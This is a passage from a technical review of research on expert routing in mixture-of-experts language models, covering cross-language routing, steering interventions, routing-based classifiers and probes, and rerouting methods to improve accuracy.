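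Bandarkar and colleagues have some evidence that middle layers do not have similar profiles for all texts. When they compared English medical instructions and mathematics problems with the English FLORES sentences, routing diverged most in the middle layers, roughly where a change of language affects it least. The differences between subjects were smaller than those between languages, and the texts differed in format as well as subject.

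A direct test of meaning would compare the routing of an English sentence with that of its Chinese translation and that of a different sentence's translation. If the first pair had much more similar routing in the middle layers, the similarity would have to come from the sentence's content. Neither study reports this comparison. The results show that middle layers route text in different languages similarly, but the shared signal could be as broad as "news report" or "noun".

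Middle-layer routing still carries some information about language. It differs much less between Bengali and Assamese, which are closely related, than between Bengali and French. It is also similar for Standard Arabic and Arabic written in Latin letters. Since the scripts differ, that similarity must come from the language or the content.

### Convergence and performance

The models answer more Belebele questions correctly in languages whose middle-layer routing is closer to English. The correlation between divergence from English and accuracy ranges from −0.80 to −0.95 across OLMoE's middle layers and from −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b, with the other two models in between. With 12 languages, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so correlations in most of gpt-oss-20b's range could be due to chance.

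More training text in a language could cause both better answers and more English-like routing. A language's similarity to English could also contribute, but Bandarkar and colleagues found much the same pattern when they measured divergence from Chinese or French instead.

Chen, Cai and colleagues propose that widely used languages do well because they share experts with English and Chinese, while Bengali and Swahili depend on experts of their own. They call an expert exclusive to a language if it is among that language's 15 most used experts in its layer and the language accounts for over 40% of its use, after adjusting for the amount of text. Exclusive experts are most common in early and late layers. But their choice of languages biases the result toward this conclusion. An expert that serves German, Spanish and French equally, because they resemble each other, is exclusive to none of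 them. Swahili and Bengali have no close relatives in the sample. If it included Hindi and Assamese, Bengali might have few exclusive experts too.

### Changing the routing

Interventions can show whether a model depends on this pattern. Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that ran much more often on English mathematics or medical text than on general English text. They then raised those experts' logits in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. The softer version adds half the standard deviation of the token's logits to the expert's logit. The harder version sets the expert's logit to the highest value in the layer, which usually forces its selection.

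The table shows accuracy before and after on a mathematics test in ten languages other than English and a medical test in 13.

| Model | Mathematics, other languages | Mathematics, English | Medicine, other languages | Medicine, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 → 78.0% | 95.2 → 94.8% | 68.2 → 69.1% | 82.4 → 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 → 58.9% | 88.0 → 85.6% | 57.8 → 58.8% | 75.5 → 75.5% |
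| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9 → 71.5% | 89.6 → 89.2% | 63.8 → 64.5% | 79.0 → 78.1% |

The English columns serve as a control. English scores fell slightly in all three models, but they should have risen if these experts simply made the models better at mathematics. The gains in other languages suggest that the models have useful experts that they select too rarely when a question is not in English.

The gains are small and uneven. Accuracy on Swahili mathematics rose by 9.6 points in gpt-oss-20b, while accuracy on Thai fell by 4.4 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers tuned the choice of experts and the strength of the intervention for each model and test. They do not describe using a separate set of questions for this tuning, so the results may be inflated. They report that the combined gain is statistically significant, and that moving the intervention slightly outside the middle layers lowered accuracy.

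They also conclude that language and task rely on entirely separate experts, because no expert passed their threshold for both. In gpt-oss-20b, 9 experts passed it for mathematics and 63 for a language other than English. Two sets of those sizes picked at random from the model's 768 experts would share no expert about 46% of the time, so the lack of overlap in that model is weak evidence of separation.

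Chen, Cai and colleagues instead prevented Qwen3-30B-A3B from selecting a language's exclusive experts in the first five layers, five middle layers or the last five. They then tested it on mathematics problems in that language and also recorded how often it answered in that language. The averages cover eight languages, including English.

| Layers with experts removed | Average accuracy | Bengali accuracy | Swahili accuracy | French accuracy | Average in the right language | French in the right language |
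|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.8% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 88.0% |
| First five | 73.1% | 53.6% | 6.8% | 87.2% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Five middle | 83.6% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 86.4% | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Last five | 78.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 88.0% | 56.9% | 3.6% |

(A more detailed table in the same paper gives 76.4% for Bengali and 30.4% for Swahili in the last row, which doesn't change the pattern.)

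Without the early experts, the model misread Bengali and Swahili questions but still answered in the right language. Without the late experts for French, it solved as many French problems as before but almost never answered in French. So the early experts seem to help the model read a language, and the late ones seem to help it write in it. Removing the late experts for German also reduced the share of Chinese questions answered in Chinese from 95.2% to 68.4%, so experts "exclusive" to one language can matter to others.

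The middle row is harder to interpret because middle layers have few exclusive experts, so this intervention removed fewer experts than the other two did. The result shows that those few hardly matter, but not that middle layers can lose experts safely. Removing equally many experts at each depth would be a fairer comparison.

The researchers also nudged Qwen3-30B-A3B's routing in layers 10 to 39 towards experts that English uses and shares with Chinese. Average accuracy on another mathematics test, in six languages, rose from 80.8% to 82.7%. Swahili, which rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, accounts for nearly two-thirds of that gain. The same nudge in early or late layers lowered the average by about one point. The researchers report the setting that worked best on the languages they tested, so the reported gain is probably too large.

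The scores give little support for the paper's claim that steering works best between related languages. German, a close relative of English, gained nothing from steering towards English, while Bengali gained 0.8 points.

Together, these experiments support the view that middle-layer experts are useful in many languages. *RA-MoE* (2026) applies this idea to training. It selects middle layers by how much their routing differs between parallel examples, and uses the English routing as a reference when fine-tuning the model for another language.

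### Agreement with the probes

The U-shaped pattern fits the results of Ye and colleagues, who trained probes on hidden states and found language mostly in the router-blind part, especially in the middle layers. Three of their six models also appear in Bandarkar and colleagues' study. The visible and blind parts differ in size, but this doesn't affect the translation studies, which compare only routing at different depths.

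The agreement is only about the shape of the pattern. Routing in the middle of the network still depends partly on language, since related languages have more similar routing there and languages that the model understands poorly are still routed differently from the rest.

The evidence on early layers conflicts. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, continued training OLMoE on 35 billion tokens in seven languages. In the resulting model, the divergence between languages was lowest in the first layer, rose unevenly through the middle layers and was highest near the end. Routing is most spread out in the early layers, and they did not normalise the divergence by entropy, so their measure may hide differences there. The continued training may also have changed the pattern. Both studies find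 strong differences between languages in the last layers.

### What a language classifier would read

None of these studies reports the accuracy of a classifier that identifies a text's language from its expert use. Ye and colleagues report normalised mutual information, but only for the parts of the hidden state. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) measures the mutual information between routing weights and linguistic category, and tests it by permuting labels across sentences.

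Telling English from another language should be easy. Each of the 63 experts in gpt-oss-20b that passed the threshold runs on a share of tokens at least 30 percentage points higher in some other language than in English. Suppose one of them runs on 12.5% of English tokens and 42.5% of Swahili tokens. In a 30-token text, it would run about four times if the text is English and 13 times if it is Swahili. Labelling a text Swahili when the expert runs eight or more times would be right about 97% of the time, if the tokens were independent. A classifier that combined several experts should do better.

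Identifying the language may be much harder in a model that learned mostly from English. Khandelwal and colleagues found that in the original OLMoE, languages other than English use largely the same experts in the final layer. A classifier might therefore detect that a text is not English but fail to distinguish Finnish from Hindi. After the continued training, the languages differed more in the experts they used.

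Even an accurate classifier could be detecting the script or the vocabulary. Khandelwal and colleagues compared the final-layer divergence between pairs of languages with several measures of the languages' similarity. Vocabulary overlap, the share of tokens two languages have in common, had the strongest rank correlation, at −0.56. The correlations for similarity in geography, sound, syntax and language family had absolute values of 0.46, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.11. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and have very similar routing. Routing differs between English and Dutch, which belong to the same family but share only about 9% of their tokens.

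The tokeniser probably also contributes to the high overlap between Hindi and Marathi. A vocabulary built mainly for English has few whole words in the Devanagari script, so the tokeniser cuts both languages into the same small set of fragments. A classifier that recognised those fragments would identify Devanagari but might not separate the two languages. However, a correlation of −0.56 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the lead over geography is modest, so vocabulary is unlikely to be the only influence.

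In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Chen, Cai and colleagues found groups of languages with similar routing at the final layer. They describe the router as organising languages by family, but shared script would explain their examples at least as well. Chinese and Japanese are from different families but share many written characters, while Russian and Ukrainian share both a family and an alphabet.

Routing in the last layers could also indicate a language other than that of the text. In OLMoE, late routing matches the next token more closely than the current one, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B the late experts control the language of the answer. If a user asks in French for an answer in English, a classifier trained on late-layer routing might therefore identify the request as English, at least near its end.

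Texts in the same language but different scripts would help to separate these explanations. Serbian is suitable because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. One could train a classifier on Cyrillic Serbian and Russian, along with Croatian and English in Latin letters, then test it on Serbian in Latin letters. Croatian would be hard to tell apart from the test texts because it is very close to Serbian and uses the same letters. If the classifier labelled those texts Croatian, that would suggest it relied mostly on script and vocabulary. A Serbian label would suggest that routing contains information about the language that does not depend on the alphabet.

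## What routing tells about the answer the model will give

If late-layer routing follows the language a model is about to write in, a prompt's routing log may also help predict the answer or whether it will be right.

A model first processes the prompt, routing each token to experts at every layer. It then generates the answer one token at a time, usually picking each token with some randomness before routing it through the layers in the same way. If a 400-token question gets a 4,000-token solution, over 90% of the entries in the routing log come from the answer. Only the entries from the prompt are available for predicting the answer before the model generates it.

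The randomness also limits the prediction. The prompt's log is the same on every attempt (apart from rounding error), so if a model solves a problem half the time, a classifier that uses only the prompt cannot distinguish the successful attempts from the failures. At best, it can estimate how often the model will succeed.

Routing can be linked to a model's answer in three ways, each requiring different evidence. It may correlate with an outcome, for example if wrong answers tend to go with heavy use of one expert. Logs alone are enough to establish this. Routing may also predict the outcome better than the hidden state does, but showing this requires a comparison with a probe on hidden states. Finally, routing may help cause the outcome, so that changing the experts changes the answer. Testing this requires an intervention.

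### Many solutions to one problem

Wang and colleagues ran solutions by 60 reasoning models through three mixture-of-experts models. The solutions were to 30 problems from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition. For each solution and layer, they listed the most-used experts, adding experts until the list covered 80% of the activations, and compared the lists by Jaccard index.

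The average overlap index was about 0.6 both for different models' solutions to the same problem and for one model's solutions to different problems. It was much higher for two attempts by one model at the same problem. This pattern held at every layer.

If two equally long lists have an index of 0.6, each shares 75% of its experts with the other. Some of this overlap is due to chance, because a list that covers 80% of the activations can be long. Two random halves of a layer's experts have an index of about 0.33, and two random sets of three-quarters of the experts have an index of about 0.6.

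Wang and colleagues conclude that another model's solution to the same problem is as "foreign" as a solution to a different problem. The problem clearly affects expert use, since changing it lowers the overlap to 0.6 when the same model writes both solutions. The problem and the writer seem to matter about equally. The comparisons always hold one of them fixed, so they don't show how much overlap remains when both change.

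A classifier that is given only the prompt has information about the problem but not about the writer's habits. If the same model always writes the answer, those habits stay the same, and the problem still helps predict which experts the answer will use. A classifier trained on one model's answers might fail on another's. The experiment doesn't compare right solutions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether expert use is related to correctness.

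### Prompts with nearly the same profile

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave pairs of related prompts to Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned mixture-of-experts model. One pair asked for explanations of different concepts in the same style, another for explanations of one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and a third for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Within each pair, expert use was nearly identical while the model processed the prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. The researchers conclude that the prompt alone doesn't show whether expert use will diverge.

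The experiment supports the narrower claim that the similarity of two prompts' expert-use profiles doesn't predict the similarity of their answers' profiles. Suppose two 50-token prompts differ only in whether they ask for an answer in "English" or "Chinese". The other 49 tokens are the same and will mostly go to the same experts, so the prompts' profiles will be nearly identical. The language word may still be easy to find in the log, since Nuriyev and Kulp could identify most tokens from their individual traces. A classifier given that word's trace could probably predict the language of the answer, and therefore much of the difference between the answers' profiles.

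A prompt-only classifier should therefore not average over the whole prompt when a few words decide what the answer will be like. Some divergence will remain unpredictable because the answer also depends on random choices, but three kinds of pair in one model are too little evidence to estimate how much.

### Deep layers that treat prompts alike

In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues found unrelated texts with matching profiles. They compared a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, with a 2,500-token passage on the history of Wimbledon. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts at nearly the same rates for both texts. Once the model began to answer the question, its expert use became less similar to its use for the passage.

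To see how general this was, they pruned the model. They found the 12 experts out of 32 that ran most often on a single handwritten paragraph, and removed the other 20 from the last layers. With the last two layers pruned, the model's prediction loss on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially more when they added answers to the prompts, whether or not gpt-oss-20b had written the answers, so the removed experts mattered more for the answers than for the prompts.

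The last two layers are therefore a poor place to look for a prompt's subject in this model, but their routing may still carry some information. The check shows that 12 experts are nearly enough for any prompt, and a router can choose four of those 12 in 495 ways. That allows up to 9 bits per token at each layer, compared with 15.1 bits for four of 32. A classifier could also use the earlier layers, since the collapse affects only the deep ones.

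Wang and colleagues suspect that the collapse comes from how gpt-oss-20b begins its replies. A chat template surrounds each request with fixed markers, and the reply opens with another fixed marker and a stock phrase such as "We need to". If the hidden states in the last layers already encode this opening, they will be much alike for all prompts, and so will the routing. Removing the template weakened the collapse. ERNIE-4.5, an instruction-tuned model that doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable collapse.

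The template can't fully explain this, because expert use in unrelated texts still grew more similar with depth after the researchers removed the template. They also pushed other models towards the same state by repeating an input up to 12 times, which strengthens whatever its tokens have in common. A classifier trained on plain text may therefore fail on the same text inside a chat template, or on very repetitive prompts.

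### Detecting an object that isn't there

A classifier that sees only the prompt works very well in one case, when the question is about an object that isn't in the image. A vision-language model, which processes an image along with the text, may well name a colour when asked "What color is the dog?" about an image with no dog. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, tested whether routing shows, before the model starts to answer, that the object is missing.

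They used GQA-Inpaint, a dataset that pairs each original image with a copy that has the object removed. The question is the same for both images. They recorded the routing weights of all the experts at the word for the object, a total of 6,144 weights in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They trained a linear probe on 20,000 pairs and tested it on 5,776 pairs from other scenes.

The probe classified 98.5% of the images correctly, and a similar probe for Gemma-4-26B-A4B classified 96.7% correctly. Their ROC-AUCs were 0.9988 and 0.9956, respectively. ROC-AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random image without the object than to a random image with it. Shuffling the labels before training the Gemma probe lowered its ROC-AUC to about 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

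The word "dog" is the same in both cases, so token identity can't explain the result. A probe on the word's starting vector was right exactly half the time. Few of the earlier experiments control for the word this well.

In this dataset, the image without the object is always an edited copy of the original that contains it, so the probe might partly detect traces of editing. Guo and colleagues found the signal mainly at the word for the object, which is evidence against a general response to edited images but doesn't rule it out. A good control would be to remove a lamp from the picture and ask about a dog that is still there.

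On 115 pairs from another dataset, OBER, the ROC-AUC dropped to 0.81 for Qwen and 0.78 for Gemma. With the cut-off chosen on the first dataset, the Qwen probe flagged 99% of the images without the object but also 69% of those with it, an accuracy of 65%. Choosing a new cut-off on half of the OBER pairs raised the accuracy to about 78%. So some of the signal carries over to new images, but much of the near-perfect score was specific to the original dataset.

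Even a perfect detector of missing objects would not predict the model's answer. On 120 pairs that a researcher had checked by hand, the Qwen probe used routing to flag 99% of the images without the object. The model still described the missing object for most of these images and answered correctly for only 37%. In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues report a related gap in multimodal mixture-of-experts models, which can perceive an image correctly but then fail at reasoning that they manage when the same problem comes as text.

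A flag for absent objects helps predict errors because absent objects cause them. The model was wrong 63% of the time about absent objects and 4% of the time about present ones. To predict the answer itself, a probe would have to identify, among only the images without the object, those for which the model will invent a colour.

Guo and colleagues used the flag to decide when to ask the model again and instruct it to check whether the object is there. Accuracy on the 120 pairs rose from 66.8% to 89.0% for Qwen and from 80.0% to 93.4% for Gemma. Most of Qwen's gain came from the instruction, since giving it for every image raised accuracy to 86.3%. The probe added 2.8 points, mostly by leaving correct answers unchanged, and halved the number of repeat requests. On OBER it added only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

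### Whether the hidden state predicts as well

The same study has the most useful comparison between routing and hidden states. All the probes below use Qwen and the same test images.

| What the probe receives | Numbers per question | ROC-AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector of the word | 2,048 | 0.5000 | 50.0% |
| Routing weights, layer 2 | 128 | 0.9836 | 94.3% |
| Routing weights, all 48 layers | 6,144 | 0.9988 | 98.5% |
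| Hidden state, average over layers | 2,048 | 0.9979 | 98.1% |
| Hidden state, last layer | 2,048 | 0.9980 | 98.2% |
| Hidden state, layer 3 | 2,048 | 0.9987 | 98.7% |

A probe on the routing weights of all 48 layers does slightly better than one on the last hidden state, but no better than one on a single early hidden state. The routing probe also has the advantage of using every layer at once. A fair comparison would use the hidden states of all 48 layers joined together. With only one layer, accuracy ranges from 83% to 94% for routing weights and from 97% to 99% for hidden states. This is expected, because a router computes its scores from the hidden state, so they can't contain more information than it does.

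Guo and colleagues accept that routing isn't better than every hidden state, but they see an advantage in knowing which expert and layer each number belongs to. The probe still isn't easy to explain. The largest of its 6,144 weights makes up only 0.16% of the total, so no single expert represents "absent". A probe that kept just 500 of the entries did almost as well as the full one.

The study therefore supports a correlation between routing and what the image contains, but not the claim that routing is the better predictor. The researchers also never changed the routing, and they state that the probe's weights don't measure any expert's causal role.

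### Changing the routing to change the answer

Experiments that alter a model's routing while it works on a question give evidence about whether routing affects the answer. Li, Li and Zhou (2025) did this in *C3PO* with OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They collected reference questions that the model had answered correctly. Then, for each test question, they used one of several methods to adjust the last token's routing weights in the last five layers.

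| Method | How it sets the new routing weights | OLMoE | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No change | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Mode finding | Moves them towards the references with the most similar routing | 72.4% | 68.8% |
| Kernel regression | Moves them towards the references with the most similar text | 76.9% | 72.5% |
| Neighbourhood gradient descent | Adjusts them to lower the loss on the references with the most similar text | 79.2% | 74.4% |
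| Oracle | Adjusts them to lower the loss on the test question itself | 85.2% | 80.8% |

The model's other parameters stayed fixed, so the changes in routing caused the changes in accuracy. In OLMoE, adjusting the routing of the last token gave 79.2% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for the first token and 71.4% for a middle token. Adjusting the last five layers gave better results than adjusting all 16. Late layers can thus strongly influence the answer, even though in gpt-oss-20b their routing on the prompt reveals little about the prompt's subject.

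The oracle uses the correct answer, so it is not a practical method. Its high score is also not proof that the original routing was bad, because tuning dozens of numbers for each question with the answer known should improve accuracy anyway. Li and colleagues say that their best method captures about 93% of the oracle, but this figure is the ratio of the two scores. The method closes 61% of the gap between the original model and the oracle in OLMoE, and 56% in DeepSeekMoE. They also compared their settings on the same benchmark average as the main result, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

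The best method needs the reference questions' correct answers, so it resembles a very small amount of fine-tuning. Kernel regression is more informative about routing because it mostly copies the routing of similar questions that the model got right, and uses their answers only to decide how far to shift the routing. Its gains of 7.0 and 6.1 points suggest that these questions share something useful in their routing. A good test would be to copy from similar questions that the model got wrong. If that helped as much, what the questions share would be unrelated to whether the model answers correctly.

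An earlier study by the same team, *R2-T2* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025), offers some evidence on that point. It applied the same methods to two vision-language models, MoAI and MoVA, whose six or seven "experts" are whole modules for different kinds of visual or language information. In MoAI, routing correlated directly with correctness. The model had relied heavily on one module, which aligns the image with language, when it answered incorrectly, while its routing for correct answers was more balanced.

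Rerouting corrected 28% of the wrong answers on a test of visual reasoning and made 2% of the right ones wrong. It also made the routing more balanced, which fits the idea that over-reliance on one module had caused some of the errors. But the module may instead be linked to errors because the questions that call for it are harder. The pattern also may not hold in language models, because a router with six options for a whole input is very different from one that picks eight of 64 experts for each token at 16 layers.

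(The study claims to capture 70–80% of the possible improvement. Its own table gives between 35% and 61%, depending on the model and benchmark.)

The replacement test by Yoon and colleagues compared the router's choice of experts with 32 alternatives for individual tokens. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's choice was the best for 52% of the easiest tokens but only 0.8% of the hardest, compared with 3% for a random pick. They attribute this to training, because the prediction loss depends only on the experts that ran and doesn't show when others would have done better.

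They then retrained only the last layer's router on comparisons between such alternatives. This changed less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, but it affected how often at least one of several attempts solved a competition problem, in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. Together with the *C3PO* results, this is good evidence that routing affects whether language models answer correctly. Someone with only the log might still not be able to predict correctness, because the better choice of experts may depend on details of the question that can't be read from the log.

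### Whether similar tasks already have similar routing

The results of mode finding suggest that the routing log is a poor guide to which reference questions to copy from, and that pretrained routers may not send similar tasks to similar experts. In OLMoE, choosing neighbours by their routing raised accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 7.0 points when a separate text-embedding model chose them. In *R2-T2*, mode finding lowered MoAI's score on two of nine benchmarks, while kernel regression raised all nine. The choice of neighbours does matter, since a better text-embedding model raised the strongest method's average score from 77.5% to 80.7%.

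Routing agrees somewhat with content at a coarse level. Wang and colleagues compared 100 web texts and 100 mathematics texts in five models and found that texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts. The reverse did not hold in some of the models, as with single tokens, so texts that use similar experts may be quite unrelated.

Useful changes to routing also seem to depend on the task. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) adjusts the routing of DeepSeek-V2-Lite during generation, using only the text so far. The changes were concentrated on a subset of experts, with different patterns for programming and mathematics problems. This suggests that the original routing was not fully adapted to either task, although it doesn't show how similar the original routing was for the two.

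The comparison between mode finding and kernel regression isn't quite fair, because kernel regression also uses the references' answers to decide how far to move the weights. A fairer test would be to run kernel regression twice on the same questions, choosing neighbours by routing in one run and by text in the other, and keeping everything else the same.
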